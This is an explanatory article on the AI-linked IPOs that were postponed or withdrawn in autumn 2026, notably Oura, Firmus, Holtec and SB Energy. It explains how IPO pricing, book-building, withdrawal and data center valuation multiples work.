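# The postponed AI-related stock market listings of autumn 2026

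## What was postponed in September 2026, and how a stock market listing works

On 22 September 2026 the news site Semafor reported that SB Energy and Holtec, two companies tied to the construction of AI data centers, had delayed their initial public offerings. An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which the shares trade on a stock exchange. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, develops data centers and power plants. Holtec is an American nuclear company. By early December at least seven more companies with some link to AI had postponed or canceled their listings.

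The Semafor report *AI-related IPOs postponed as investors grow cautious* (Goswami, 2026) took the news of both delays from a New York Times article published the day before, which attributed them to investors balking. It also noted that SoftBank was selling junk bonds to invest in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and that demand for the bonds appeared healthy. Junk bonds are the debts of borrowers whom rating agencies consider relatively likely to default, so they pay a higher return. Investors were therefore willing to lend to SoftBank in the same week that share buyers held back from its subsidiary. Goswami called investors' appetite "uneven at best". The main AI investments, which the report calls "first-order AI trades", were holding up, but "a fragility is emerging further down the chain among smaller deals".

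The chain starts with AI labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train AI models and sell access to them. Chipmakers, above all Nvidia, design the processors that run the models. AI cloud companies, such as CoreWeave and the London firm Nscale, buy those chips, usually with borrowed money, and rent them out. Data center developers put up the buildings and lease them to users of computing power, and power suppliers provide the electricity. The money for these other companies comes from the labs and their customers, but much of it is promised and not yet paid. Nscale, for example, was two years old and had $51 billion of contracted revenue that it had not yet earned, according to Dina's *Nscale targets a US IPO on a $51bn contract backlog* (2026). The layers also overlap. SB Energy plans to run both data centers and the power plants that feed them. SoftBank and OpenAI are both investors in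 SB Energy and its main tenants, according to *SoftBank-backed power infrastructure developer SB Energy files* (2026), a note from the IPO research firm Renaissance Capital. Nvidia is also an investor, and a "residual value guarantor", which generally means it promises to cover the shortfall if an asset ends up worth less than an agreed sum. Latitude Media reported that none of SB Energy's data center capacity was operating when the company filed for its IPO.

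The word "smaller" in Semafor's summary fits Holtec better than SB Energy. Holtec's offering was worth at most $900 million, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Holtec suspends IPO plans* (2026). SB Energy was seeking $5 billion to $7 billion at a valuation of more than $50 billion, according to US media reports cited in Jiji Press' *SoftBank-Linked SB Energy Files for U.S. IPO* (2026). That would have been about as much as, or more than, the $5.6 billion that the chipmaker Cerebras raised in May 2026, in what Renaissance Capital called the largest AI IPO ever. The two postponed deals had their place in the chain, far from the labs, in common more than their size.

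### The stages of an IPO

An American IPO takes months, and SB Energy's attempt shows the early part of the process. On 20 May 2026 the company said that it planned to file a confidential draft registration statement, according to Bloomberg's *SoftBank-Backed Firm to File for IPO on Data Center Ambition* (2026). A company uses a registration statement to register its shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, which it must do before selling them to the public. By the end of that month SoftBank had hired the underwriters, the banks that market an IPO, collect orders and sell the shares. The five banks were JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Citi and Mizuho, and the listing could come as early as September, according to The Star's *SoftBank hires banks for US IPOs of SB Energy* (2026).

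Confidential filing lets a company work through the regulator's questions before competitors and investors see its accounts. It also lets a company halt its listing with almost no public record. Switch, a data center operator, filed confidentially and then delayed its IPO. The delay became known only through unnamed people quoted by Reuters in *Analysis-Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others*, which KSL published on 22 October. Any count of postponements is therefore probably too low, since some companies will have stopped at this stage without anyone telling a reporter.

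The company then files publicly. For most American companies this means a Form S-1, which contains the prospectus, a description of the business, its accounts, its risks and how it will use the money it raises. SB Energy published its S-1 on 1 September. It had applied to list on Nasdaq under the symbol SBE but had not yet decided how many shares to sell or at what price, according to SoftBank Group's *SB Energy Announces Public Filing of Registration Statement* (2026). News of the postponement followed within three weeks. Investors can hold back this early because US rules let a company sound out large funds in private before it formally starts selling.

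SEC staff meanwhile read the filing and send written comments, and the company responds with amended versions until the staff have no more questions. The staff check whether the company has disclosed what investors need to know, not whether the shares are worth buying. This review alone can delay a listing. Nscale filed publicly on 18 September (Deutscher, 2026, *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal*). A month later its IPO had slipped, partly because it had to deal with SEC comments, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. At least part of the delay therefore came from the review process and did not reflect a judgment about AI.

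Once the review is nearly over, the company publishes the number of shares on offer and the range of prices it expects per share. *Holtec Postponed Its IPO* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that Holtec reached this step, offering 50 million shares at $15 to $18 each, or $750 million to $900 million in total. That total excludes the overallotment option, the underwriters' right to sell some extra shares if demand is strong. Companies often stop just before this step, because outsiders can measure any later retreat against a published range. In March 2026, PayPay, SoftBank's digital payments business and not an AI company, was about to file a prospectus with a price range but delayed the start of marketing instead, according to Bloomberg's *SoftBank’s PayPay Is Said to Delay Start of US IPO Marketing* (2026).

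Once the price range is published, executives go on a roadshow, a series of presentations to fund managers that usually lasts a week or two. During the roadshow, the underwriters collect orders at different prices, a process called book-building. The company and its banks then fix a single price, normally on the evening before trading starts, and divide the shares among the buyers. A company can withdraw fairly easily until the price is set. Oura, which makes smart rings, began its roadshow on 21 September, hoping to raise up to $2.2 billion, and called off the sale on 29 September, the day it planned to set the price. Those dates come from Huxiu's *AI公司的IPO，开始集体踩刹车了* (2026), a Chinese survey of the stalled listings whose title translates as "AI companies' IPOs have begun braking together".

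Instead of stopping at that point, sellers can take a lower price or offer fewer shares. Renaissance Capital recorded two earlier listings from the AI supply chain that went ahead this way. Csquare, a data center operator, sold its shares below the range, and they then fell 2%. Standard Nuclear, which makes nuclear fuel, cut its offering by more than half, and its shares then fell 18%. In May, by contrast, Cerebras enlarged its offering and priced it above a range it had already raised, and its shares rose 68% on the first day. A company that pulls out at the pricing stage could usually have sold its shares at some price, but its owners preferred to keep them. A late postponement is therefore evidence that sellers wanted more than buyers would pay, rather than that there were no buyers.

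Listings in Australia and Singapore, where two of the autumn's cases arose, have different regulators and rules, but filing, marketing, taking orders and pricing happen in much the same sequence.

### Postponement, withdrawal and unannounced delay

News reports use "postpone", "pull", "shelve", "pause" and "cancel" loosely, but whether an IPO is postponed or withdrawn affects what the company can do next. In a postponement, the company stops or delays its IPO but keeps its filing on record, so it can update the figures and resume later. In a withdrawal, it formally cancels its filing or offer and would have to start again.

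Holtec postponed its listing on 17 September, citing market conditions, and its chief executive said worries about the AI sector had played a part, according to World Nuclear News' *Holtec postpones planned stock market launch* (2026). Huxiu reports that Holtec then withdrew the filing altogether on 25 September. Semafor's description of Holtec as a company that had delayed its IPO was accurate on 22 September, but the withdrawal made it out of date.

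Firmus, an Australian data center company with Nvidia among its shareholders, is the other clear withdrawal. Levi (2026), in *Nvidia-backed AI startup Firmus abruptly cancels $5 billion IPO*, noted that the company canceled just days after signaling strong demand. Holloway (2026), in *Nvidia-Backed Firmus Confirms IPO Withdrawal After Weak Demand*, reported that the listing would have been Australia's second largest. Two weeks later, the Reuters story that KSL carried grouped Firmus with AirTrunk, a data center operator that had only put its plans on hold, as companies that had "pulled or paused" their offerings.

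In an unannounced delay, the target date passes or moves without a statement from the company, and the public learns of it from anonymous sources who know the plans. For example, in June 2026 investingLive (2026) relayed a New York Times report that OpenAI was now looking to 2027 for its IPO. Such reports are weaker evidence than a company statement. Reuters's sources on Switch and Nscale stressed that the plans could change, and a company can move an unannounced date again without having to disclose it.

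Companies outside AI also postpone their listings. In February 2026 BNN Bloomberg (2026) listed companies that had shrunk, delayed or withdrawn their American IPOs within a few weeks, including the stockbroker Clear Street and the Brazilian financial technology company Agibank. So we can learn little from a single postponement. The autumn cases need explaining because so many happened close together and because most of the companies serve the same few customers.

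### The postponements from September to December 2026

SB Energy, Holtec and Oura delayed their listings in September, and the delays reached Asia and Australia in October. Days after Firmus gave up on its listing, AirTrunk's delay became public. AirTrunk, backed by the investment firm Blackstone, had planned to list a real estate investment trust (REIT) in Singapore. A REIT owns property and pays most of the rent to its shareholders. According to AsiaOne's *AirTrunk to delay Singapore IPO, WSJ reports* (2026), the company had meant to start in September or October but held off because of market conditions. On 22 October Reuters also reported delays at Switch, Nscale and the South Korean AI chip startup Elice.

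In November DayOne, a data center operator in Singapore, paused its plan to list on Nasdaq by the end of the year. It had filed in October and, as of 20 November, had made no final decision, according to TMTPost's *受数据中心及市场担忧影响，DayOne据悉暂缓美国IPO计划*, a Chinese news item on investors' doubts about data center valuations. Nscale then delayed its listing a second time. In August, Deutscher's *AI data center builder Nscale reportedly seeking $3B IPO* (2026) had put its target at $3 billion. By 3 December the company was considering the first quarter of 2027, most likely March, according to Eastmoney's *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026), whose title refers to the strain the delay puts on a $44.6 billion contract with Anthropic. By late October SB Energy had begun to consider waiting until December or the following year, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting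 Until December or Later for an IPO*.

The table gives the date on which each company announced its decision or on which the press reported it.

| Date (2026) | Company | Sum sought | What happened | Latest known status | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 September | Holtec, nuclear power | $750–900 million | Postponed after publishing a price range | Withdrew its filing on 25 September | Moltzen; Huxiu |
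| 21 September | SB Energy, data centers and power | $5–7 billion | Postponed after its public filing | Weighing December or 2027 (late October) | Goswami; Jiji Press; The Information |
| 29 September | Oura, smart rings | Up to $2.2 billion | Postponed on the day set for pricing | Postponed (mid-October) | Huxiu |
| 9 October | Firmus, data centers | About $5 billion | Withdrew during marketing | Withdrawn (October) | Levi; Holloway |
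| 13 October | AirTrunk, data center REIT | About $1.5 billion | On hold before launch | Possibly 2027 (mid-October) | AsiaOne; Huxiu |
| 22 October | Switch, data centers | – | Moved back after a confidential filing | Aiming for later in 2026 (22 October) | KSL |
| 22 October | Elice, AI chips | – | Shelved its plans | Shelved (22 October) | KSL |
| 22 October | Nscale, AI cloud | About $3 billion | Moved back after its public filing, then again in December | First quarter of 2027, probably March (3 December) | Deutscher; KSL; Eastmoney |
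| 20 November | DayOne, data centers | Up to $5 billion | Paused after filing | Possibly 2027, no final decision (20 November) | TMTPost |

The seven companies with a known target had hoped to raise roughly $22 billion to $25 billion in total. Oura is the exception in the group, since it sells rings to consumers rather than computing power, and its link to AI lies mostly in how investors thought of it. By 22 October, KSL reported, Anthropic was the only company left on what had been a full autumn calendar of technology IPOs, as some of the others were reluctant to compete with it for the same investors' money. It planned to sell its shares in mid-November, though the people who described the plan cautioned that the dates could change.

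## How the price of a new share is set, and why Oura called off its sale

Before an IPO, the shares have no market price. The underwriters estimate one from the company's accounts and the share prices of similar listed companies, and the price range comes from this estimate. Large funds know how much they would pay, which the underwriters do not, and some have studied the industry for years. Through book-building, the underwriters try to learn what the funds know before fixing the price.

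### Why investors understate their interest

A fund has good reason to hide its estimate of a new share's value from the underwriters. Suppose it has correctly worked out that the share will trade at $46 once listed. If the fund places a halfhearted order, the underwriters may set the IPO price at $41, and the fund gains $5 on every share it receives. If it tells them what it knows, they may charge $46, and it would gain nothing.

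Lawrence Benveniste and Paul Spindt described a way around this problem in *How Investment Bankers Determine the Offer Price and Allocation of New Issues* (1989). Underwriters decide how many shares each investor gets as well as the price everyone pays. They can therefore give more shares to investors who admit they are keen, and raise the price by less than the good news would justify. If the fund stayed quiet and received 1 million shares at $41, it would gain $5 million. If it would get 2 million shares for revealing its interest, it would gain more by doing so at any IPO price below $43.50. At $43 it would make $6 million. The seller would still give up $3 a share compared with the later market price, or $150 million on a sale of 50 million shares, but it would have given up $250 million without the fund's information. Benveniste and Spindt also showed that repeated dealings help the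 seller, because an underwriter who can leave a fund out of future IPOs can get honest information from it with a smaller discount.

If this account is right, shares priced above the original range should still be too cheap, because the underwriters have to reward the keen investors. Kathleen Weiss Hanley found this pattern, known as partial adjustment, in a 1993 study of 1,430 American IPOs from the 1980s. Shares priced above the range rose by about 21% on average at the start of trading, those priced within it by 10%, and those priced below it by less than 1%. The jump at Cerebras and the small fall at Csquare fit the pattern, though two cases are weak evidence. Hanley could measure gains only for IPOs that went through, so her averages leave out the offerings with the weakest demand, which never got a price.

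The reason for this pattern is less settled. Francesca Cornelli and David Goldreich studied a European bank's order books and reported in 2001 that the bank gave more shares to investors whose orders named a maximum price, which is consistent with the theory. Tim Jenkinson and Howard Jones found little sign of this in another bank's books in 2004. That bank mostly favored investors it expected to keep the shares. Tim Loughran and Jay Ritter pointed out in 2002 that IPO prices also adjust only partially to rises in the general stock market, which are public, so nobody needs a reward for revealing them. Rewarding investors for their candor is therefore probably only part of the explanation. Whatever the reason, investors in an IPO expect to pay less than they think the shares are worth, and the seller has to decide how large a discount it will accept.

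### The right to call off the sale

The seller can also refuse to sell. Its minimum price depends on its alternatives, which are to stay private, borrow, or sell shares to a few selected investors in a private round. It usually keeps that minimum secret. If book-building shows that the price will be lower, the seller can call off the sale, though it will still owe some fees, lose several months of work and face some embarrassment. The underwriters generally earn their commission only if the sale goes through, so they have a reason to prefer a low price to no sale.

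Walid Busaba, Lawrence Benveniste and Re-Jin Guo argued in *The Option to Withdraw IPOs During the Premarket* (2001) that this right can raise the price even when the seller never uses it. Suppose there is an even chance that a price of $41 would make the seller cancel. For the fund that is hiding its enthusiasm, keeping quiet is then worth $2.5 million on average instead of $5 million, because half the time it gets no shares. The underwriters can therefore charge up to $44.75, instead of $43.50, and still make honesty the fund's better choice. Busaba and colleagues also found this effect in real offerings, where companies whose characteristics suggested they were more likely to withdraw sold their shares at a smaller discount.

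The threat works only if investors believe the seller can do without the money. A company that has just called off its IPO therefore has reason to look relaxed, both to reassure employees and to bargain better next time. This may explain why Oura's chief executive, Tom Hale, said "we have the luxury of choosing our moment" in the company's statement, quoted in *Smart-ring maker Oura delays $2 billion IPO* (Primack, 2026).

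### How a sale can be oversubscribed and still fail

An offering is oversubscribed when investors order more shares than the seller is offering. How oversubscribed it is depends on the price. The table shows an invented order book for 50 million shares with a price range of $40 to $44. Each row counts all orders from investors willing to pay at least the price shown. The last column counts only orders from long-only investors, which are funds, such as pension and mutual funds, that buy shares to hold and do not bet on falling prices.

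| Price per share | Shares ordered | Orders as a multiple of the 50 million on offer | Of which from long-only investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 250 million | 5.0 | 40 million |
| $41 | 150 million | 3.0 | 30 million |
| $42 | 90 million | 1.8 | 20 million |
| $43 | 60 million | 1.2 | 12 million |
| $44 | 35 million | 0.7 | 5 million |

The offering is five times oversubscribed at $40, but at $44 the underwriters cannot find buyers for 15 million of the shares. The highest price at which orders exceed supply is $43, but funds that expect to receive only a fraction of their order tend to order more than they want. If every fund has ordered twice what it wants, true demand is 30 million shares at $43 and 45 million at $42, and it covers the sale only at $41 or below. The underwriters will also want to leave some buyers short of shares, so that they buy more in the market on the first day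 and support the price.

The mix of buyers makes matters worse. Even at $40, long-only funds want fewer shares than the seller is offering, and at $42 they want 20 million. The remaining orders come from buyers such as hedge funds, some of which plan to sell within days if the price jumps. These buyers care mainly about the discount, so their orders shrink quickly as the price rises.

Now suppose that the owners will not sell below $42. They call off the sale, and they can truthfully announce that demand was strong.

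### Oura's offering

Oura's ring tracks sleep, activity and heart health, and an app turns the readings into scores and AI-generated guidance. Hardware brought in 80% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of its 2026 financial year and subscriptions the other 20%, according to Renaissance Capital's *Oura Farming* (2026). Oura had 5.7 million paying members and expected full-year revenue to rise 90%, according to ABC News' *Smart ring maker Oura puts off initial public offering* (2026), an Associated Press story.

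AI mattered mainly for the price Oura was asking. In its filing, the company argued that constant use of the ring produces data that improve its AI-driven health insights, which keep members subscribed and produce more data. It said rivals would struggle to copy this advantage (Fierce Healthcare, *Smart ring maker Oura files to go public*). Kat Siu, a vice president at IPOX, which builds stock indexes of newly listed companies, told Chittum (2026, *Why Oura really pulled its IPO*) that investors could more or less justify the valuation if they saw Oura as an AI-enabled health platform, but that it was "pretty hefty" for a maker of rings.

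Oura's valuation depends on which shares are counted. Dina (2026), in *'Oura will not receive any proceeds'*, gives 320 million common shares, or about 356 million including employees' stock options and the shares Oura has promised them. At $42 a share, the middle of the range, the company was worth $13.4 billion on the first count and $14.9 billion on the second. Investors had valued it at $11 billion in a private round in the autumn of 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Smart Ring Maker Oura Said to Plan Tender Offer at 25% Discount* (2026), Oura was planning a few months later to let shareholders sell at roughly 25% below the price in that round, which implies a value of a little over $8 billion. Primack reports that Oura completed such a sale, worth $534 million, in February. If it kept to the planned discount, the valuation it sought in September was 60% to 80% higher than the one its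 own shareholders had accepted seven months before. Growth of 90% a year could explain much of that increase, and shareholders who want cash early often accept a discount. Even so, a fund manager who knew about the February sale had reason to push for a lower price.

Dina writes that a month before the roadshow Oura had hoped to raise $3 billion, which it later scaled back to $2.2 billion. The drugmaker Eli Lilly had indicated interest in buying up to $100 million of shares and the investment firm Dragoneer up to $300 million, according to KSL's *Oura targets $15.62 billion valuation in US IPO*, a Reuters story. At $42 a share, that would have covered up to 9.5 million shares, nearly a fifth of the sale. Such indications are not normally binding. Lilly had already invested $50 million that would convert into shares at the IPO.

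A source familiar with the sale told Primack that it was about five times oversubscribed, but that Oura basically could not get the price it wanted. Primack adds that the orders did not show a willingness to pay the top of the range. The invented order book shows the same situation, but nobody has published the real one, so we do not know how many orders Oura had at $40 or at $42, or whether the owners' minimum lay inside the range. Chittum also got the fivefold figure from an unnamed source, possibly the same person, and anyone close to a failed sale has a reason to mention strong demand.

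The figure is also weaker evidence of demand than it sounds. Five times 50 million is 250 million shares, close to four-fifths of all the common stock Oura would have had after the sale, so few of the funds placing those orders can have expected to receive what they asked for. Some other investors placed no orders because they thought the valuation too high, according to a Bloomberg report that Chittum cites.

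Most of the buyers who placed orders were short-term investors. Long-only investors took little part in the offering, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters for the analysis that KSL carried on 22 October. If that is right, Oura could perhaps have sold every share at some price within its range, but the price might then have fallen as short-term holders sold. The same article refers to "Oura's recent IPO", but Reuters most likely meant the attempted sale, which almost certainly had not gone through. Chittum described the IPO as called off on 6 October, and Huxiu still listed it among the stalled offerings in the middle of the month. A $2 billion Nasdaq listing in the few days before the article appeared would have made headlines, and there is no known report of one since.

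### New shares and insiders' shares

In an IPO, a company can sell new shares to raise money for itself, and existing owners can sell some of their own shares and keep the proceeds. Of the 50 million shares in Oura's offering, 13.5 million were new and 36.5 million belonged to existing shareholders. Oura's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 3 September, stated that the company would receive nothing from the owners' shares, but it left the number of shares and the price blank, so the public could not see this split at first.

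At $42 the arithmetic is as follows, before fees:

- Oura would have received 13.5 million × $42 = $567 million, or 27% of the total.
- The selling shareholders would have received 36.5 million × $42 = $1,533 million, or 73%.

Each dollar off the price would have cost the sellers $36.5 million and the company $13.5 million. Pricing the shares at the bottom of the range instead of the top would have cost the sellers $146 million. If the underwriters had fully used their option to sell 7.5 million extra shares, all of which were also to come from existing owners, each dollar off the price would have cost the sellers $44 million.

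Primack notes that the large share of insiders' stock "put a premium on pricing". A data center developer that needs cash to finish a building may accept a poor price rather than leave it unfinished. Insiders who are cashing out gain only the price, so if it is too low they can keep their shares and try again later. Oura was under little visible pressure to go ahead. Its accounts show a loss of $924 million, but that is after a $985 million premium it had paid to buy back shares from early investors, according to The Next Web's *Oura’s $924m loss is the price of buying back its own shares*. Without the premium, it would have made a profit of about $60 million. Oura borrowed part of the money for the buyback, but it did not depend on the IPO to stay in business.

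The owners also had to think about the shares they were keeping. Telecompaper's *Smart ring maker Oura starts IPO to raise over USD 2 billion* estimated that only about 15% of Oura's stock would have been available for public trading. Existing owners would have kept roughly 270 million shares, so every dollar off the price would have cut the paper value of their holdings by about $270 million. A private company can keep quoting the valuation from its last funding round for years, but after a cheap IPO, Oura's owners would have seen a lower valuation every trading day.

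Buyers tend to be wary of insiders' shares for a different reason. The sellers know the company better than anyone, so investors may wonder why they want to get out. In Hayne Leland and David Pyle's well-known 1977 model of this problem, owners show their confidence in a business by keeping a large stake in it. Nearly three-quarters of the Oura shares on sale came from insiders, but insiders as a group would have kept about 85% of the company, which the model would treat as a sign of confidence. Dina calls cash-outs normal in a listing this late in a company's life and considers only the proportion unusual. Venture capital funds also have to return money to their own investors eventually, whatever they think of the company's prospects. The insiders' selling is therefore weak evidence that Oura's owners doubted the business, and better evidence that they had little to gain from a low price.

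### Oura's stated reason

Oura blamed "uncertainty in the IPO market" and said it was postponing the sale "despite strong demand". According to Telecompaper's *Oura postpones share offering amid IPO market uncertainty*, it had not yet sold any shares, and the SEC had not declared its registration effective. This is normal, because the SEC usually does so just before the shares are priced.

The specialists Chittum interviewed doubted that market conditions were the reason. "They always blame it on market conditions," said Jay Ritter, who runs a research program on IPOs at the University of Florida and whose 2002 paper with Loughran questioned the standard account of IPO pricing. He added that companies never admit they had unrealistic ideas of their own worth. Siu asked what else Oura could have said. Gil Luria, head of technology research at the financial firm D.A. Davidson, called the explanation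 "a little bit of a stretch", since the market had been "remarkably stable". The S&P 500 index of large American companies was up more than 13% for the year and within 1% of its record. Luria thought investors remembered Peloton and GoPro, two makers of fitness and sports gadgets that also told investors they were part of a lasting trend when they listed. Peloton's shares have since fallen 82% from their IPO price, and GoPro's have fallen 94%.

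Luria's argument about the stock index is the weakest of these, because Oura had pointed to the market for IPOs, which can do badly while large listed companies do well. According to Renaissance Capital, cited by ABC News, IPOs tailed off in the third quarter because of worries about AI spending, the Federal Reserve's return to raising interest rates, and a surge in bond yields. Primack's source also attributed the low price partly to swings in bond yields and oil prices. That source was presumably close to the deal and so had a motive to blame outside events, but also admitted that Oura had failed to get the price it wanted, which the company's own statement left out.

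If Ritter is right that companies blame the market whether or not it is at fault, we can't tell from Oura's statement whether the market caused the postponement. The same is true of Holtec's statement.

The two explanations also overlap. Higher bond yields reduce what investors will pay today for profits they expect years from now, so a bad week in the bond market and an overpriced share can look the same in an order book. The timing helps to tell them apart. When Oura chose its range on 21 September, it knew that Holtec had postponed four days earlier, and Reuters reported that day that the autumn season had had "a subdued start" because of volatile markets. Oura could therefore have allowed for general nervousness in the range. If the market was the main reason, either conditions worsened noticeably over the next eight days or Oura had hoped for an improvement that did not come. The bond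 and oil swings that Primack's source mentioned may have worsened conditions enough. But some buyers stayed away because of the valuation, and demand from long-only investors was thin, which suggests that $40 to $44 was ambitious to begin with.

Most likely, the owners wanted more than patient investors would pay, and a difficult market widened the gap. If Oura tries again, it may become clearer how much each contributed. A sale at a similar valuation once bond markets have calmed, without a further jump in revenue to justify it, would support the company's explanation, while a much lower price range in a calm market would support Ritter's.

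## Firmus and the dispute over what an unfinished data center company is worth

Firmus, the Australian company that withdrew its IPO ten days after Oura postponed its listing, had revenue of only $50.8 million and lost $68.2 million in the year to June 2026, according to *What Does Firmus Do?* (Sean, 2026). Its first asking price valued the company at about 600 times that revenue. Nearly all of that price was for data centers that did not exist yet, whereas fund managers could at least judge Oura by the rings it was selling.

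Firmus began in 2019 as a bitcoin miner. It now builds data centers and is also an AI cloud company. Its customers include Meta and OpenAI, and it owns or leases its data halls. It runs one site in Melbourne and one in Singapore. Five more are under construction or planned, in Tasmania, in Kuala Lumpur and on the Indonesian island of Batam.

### From $5.5 billion to $30 billion in six months

Investors in two private rounds valued Firmus at $5.5 billion in April 2026 and $10.5 billion in August. In October it sought a valuation of about $30 billion. These figures overstate the rise in the share price. If a company worth $8.5 billion sells $2 billion of new shares, it is then worth $10.5 billion because it has $2 billion more in cash, but each share is worth the same as before. Investors call the value before the new money arrives "pre-money" and the value afterwards "post-money".

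All three Firmus figures are most likely post-money. Firmus (2026) used that word for the $5.5 billion when it announced a $505 million investment led by the fund manager Coatue, and again for the August figure, in a release TelecomTV reprinted as *Firmus announces fully subscribed US$2bn strategic equity investment*. For the IPO, Reuters's *Australian Nvidia-backed AI data centre operator Firmus scraps $5 billion IPO* (Murdoch and Chen, 2026) gives an equity valuation of $30.6 billion at A$11 a share. Information Age's *Australian data centre company Firmus scraps ASX float* (2026) gives the same sum in Australian dollars, A$43.7 billion, as the market capitalization at listing, which normally includes the new shares.

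The price per share is a fairer comparison. The table shows estimates derived from the IPO terms, at October's exchange rate of about 70 US cents to the Australian dollar. These assume that all the shares in the IPO were new and that Firmus issued few others between the sales. The last row shows the lower price that the underwriters later tried, for the same number of shares.

| Sale (2026) | New money | Post-money value | Pre-money value | Approximate price per share |
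|---|---|---|---|---|
| April, private round | $0.5 billion | $5.5 billion | $5.0 billion | A$2.90 |
| August, private round | $2.0 billion | $10.5 billion | $8.5 billion | A$4.50 |
| October, IPO as first priced | $5.0 billion | $30.6 billion | $25.6 billion | A$11.00 |
| October, IPO at the reduced price | $3.7 billion | $22.9 billion | $19.2 billion | A$8.25 |

The August round therefore raised the share price by about 55%, although *Nvidia-backed Firmus raises $2bn more, doubling its value to over $10.5bn* (Dina, 2026) described the valuation as roughly doubled. From April to October the share price would have risen to nearly four times its starting level, not the nearly six times that the headline figures suggest. Most of the increase came in the last two months. On 14 September, *Firmus seeks $5bn in its ASX float at a $10.5bn value* (Dina, 2026) still reported that the company would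 list at a little over its August valuation.

Private and public prices can differ this much partly because different people set them. In a private round, a company negotiates with the few investors who like it most, and those who think it overpriced stay away. The buyers may also get protections that ordinary shareholders lack. Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev examined the terms of 135 American private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion, and estimated in 2020 that those valuations were on average 48% too high, because they were calculated as if every share carried the best protections. Some Firmus investors had such a protection, which according to Sean entitled them to bonus shares if the company had not listed by 30 November. August's buyers paid A$4.50 a share, less than half the IPO price. If they were among the investors with this protection, part of the A$4.50 was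 for the promised bonus shares, and an ordinary share was worth less.

### The failed sale

Firmus fixed its price at A$11 before its main book-building, whereas an American company would have published a price range. On 5 October, The Bull's *Firmus IPO* (2026) reported that demand already exceeded the basic offer and that trading would start on 23 October. According to Information Age, the underwriters and brokers were telling investors much the same. Morgan Stanley, one of the underwriters, had suggested that Firmus could be worth $65 billion to $90 billion, two to three times the asking price.

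The next day Greg Boorer, the founder of CDC, Firmus's landlord in Melbourne, revealed that the two companies had dropped a A$73 billion partnership to build AI data centers around Australia. Boorer said the two sides were "misaligned", and Firmus's co-chief executive, Oliver Curtis, said they had agreed to part earlier in the year. Even if they had, the news came out while fund managers were deciding whether to buy.

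By Wednesday night the underwriters were considering a price of A$9. On Thursday two Australian newspapers reported that the underwriters had tried to rescue the sale at around A$8.25, according to *Hero to zero* (2026), an AAP news agency report. Firmus withdrew on Friday 9 October. The board blamed market volatility and said the available terms did not reflect the strength of the business and its long-term growth outlook.

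If Firmus could have sold at A$8.25, its refusal is odd, because the price was still more than 80% above August's and Firmus, unlike Oura, had large bills for chips coming due. The board's wording implies that it could have sold on some terms. But Bloomberg reported that the orders pointed to no clear price or deal structure when order-taking closed, according to 杨's news article *英伟达支持的Firmus取消IPO，AI数据中心融资遇冷* ("Nvidia-backed Firmus cancels IPO as AI data center funding cools"). So there may not have been enough buyers even at A$8.25.

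Maas Group, a listed industrial company in New South Wales, owns 3.2% of the unlisted Firmus and is also one of its suppliers. AAP reports that Maas shares fell by more than 20% on the Thursday, to A$4.96, and that Maas attributed the fall to speculation about the IPO. 杨 puts the largest fall during trading at 30%, a one-day record. Using the share count behind the table, Maas's stake was worth about A$1.2 billion at A$11 per Firmus share and A$0.9 billion at A$8.25. Maas's investors also had to consider whether Firmus could keep paying for what it bought from Maas.

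### EV+1/EBIT+2

Investors often judge a company's price by dividing its enterprise value (EV) by its yearly operating profit (EBIT, or earnings before interest and tax). Enterprise value is the market value of the company's shares plus its net debt, which is what it owes minus its cash. Firmus had no profit to divide by, so its underwriters used a variant called EV+1/EBIT+2. According to 杨's summary of an explanation by Antony Currie of Reuters Breakingviews, this variant uses the net debt a company expects to have in a year and the operating profit it expects in two years.

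The reasoning is that data center developers borrow up to 90% of their construction costs and can begin to earn revenue about a year later. Their current financial statements therefore show neither the debt they will take on nor the profit it should bring. Comparing one year's debt with the next year's profit matches a building's cost with its first full year of earnings. This comparison is sensible if the project finishes on time.

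A hypothetical developer's shares are worth $10 billion at the IPO price. The company expects to have $10 billion of net debt in a year and to make $2 billion of operating profit in the year after that, so its multiple is (10 + 10) ÷ 2 = 10. If buyers consider that multiple fair, the shares are worth ten times the operating profit, minus the net debt. The table shows what happens if construction costs $2 billion more than planned, if half of the new capacity opens a year late, or both.

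| Case | Net debt in one year | Operating profit in two years | Multiple at the IPO price | Shareholders' part at a multiple of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On plan | $10 billion | $2 billion | 10 | $10 billion |
| Higher costs | $12 billion | $2 billion | 11 | $8 billion |
| Half the capacity late | $10 billion | $1 billion | 20 | Nothing |
| Higher costs and half late | $12 billion | $1 billion | 22 | Nothing, and lenders are $2 billion short |

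The $2 billion in higher costs barely changes the multiple, but shareholders lose a fifth of their money because they bear all of it. A delay doubles the multiple and makes the shares look worthless. This overstates the loss, because the delayed half will still earn its profit a year later. If nothing else goes wrong, shareholders lose about one year's profit on that half, or $1 billion. But something else usually does go wrong. Chips lose value while the building is unfinished, and customers can often claim compensation or cancel if capacity arrives late.

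The underwriters could also hide the delay by moving both dates back a year. The finished half makes $1 billion, enough to pay 8% interest on the debt, so the developer still owes about $10 billion after two years. In the third year it makes the full $2 billion, and the multiple is 10 again. Critics quoted by 杨 made a similar point about Firmus, saying that a problem with permits, equipment, power or water turns "+1" into "+2" or "+3" and delays the profit.

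They also objected that a company can raise its enterprise value by assuming it will spend more. In the example, each $1 billion of borrowing brings $200 million of profit, which buyers value at $2 billion. If the developer adds another $1 billion of construction to its plan, its shares gain $1 billion on paper before any work has begun.

Delays were a real possibility. 杨 notes that in the week of the sale, a 1.3-gigawatt campus for Oracle fell behind schedule and the developers of another large project, Jupiter, invoked force majeure, a contract clause that excuses delays outside a company's control. AAP reported that two of Firmus's planned sites in Tasmania had faced local opposition.

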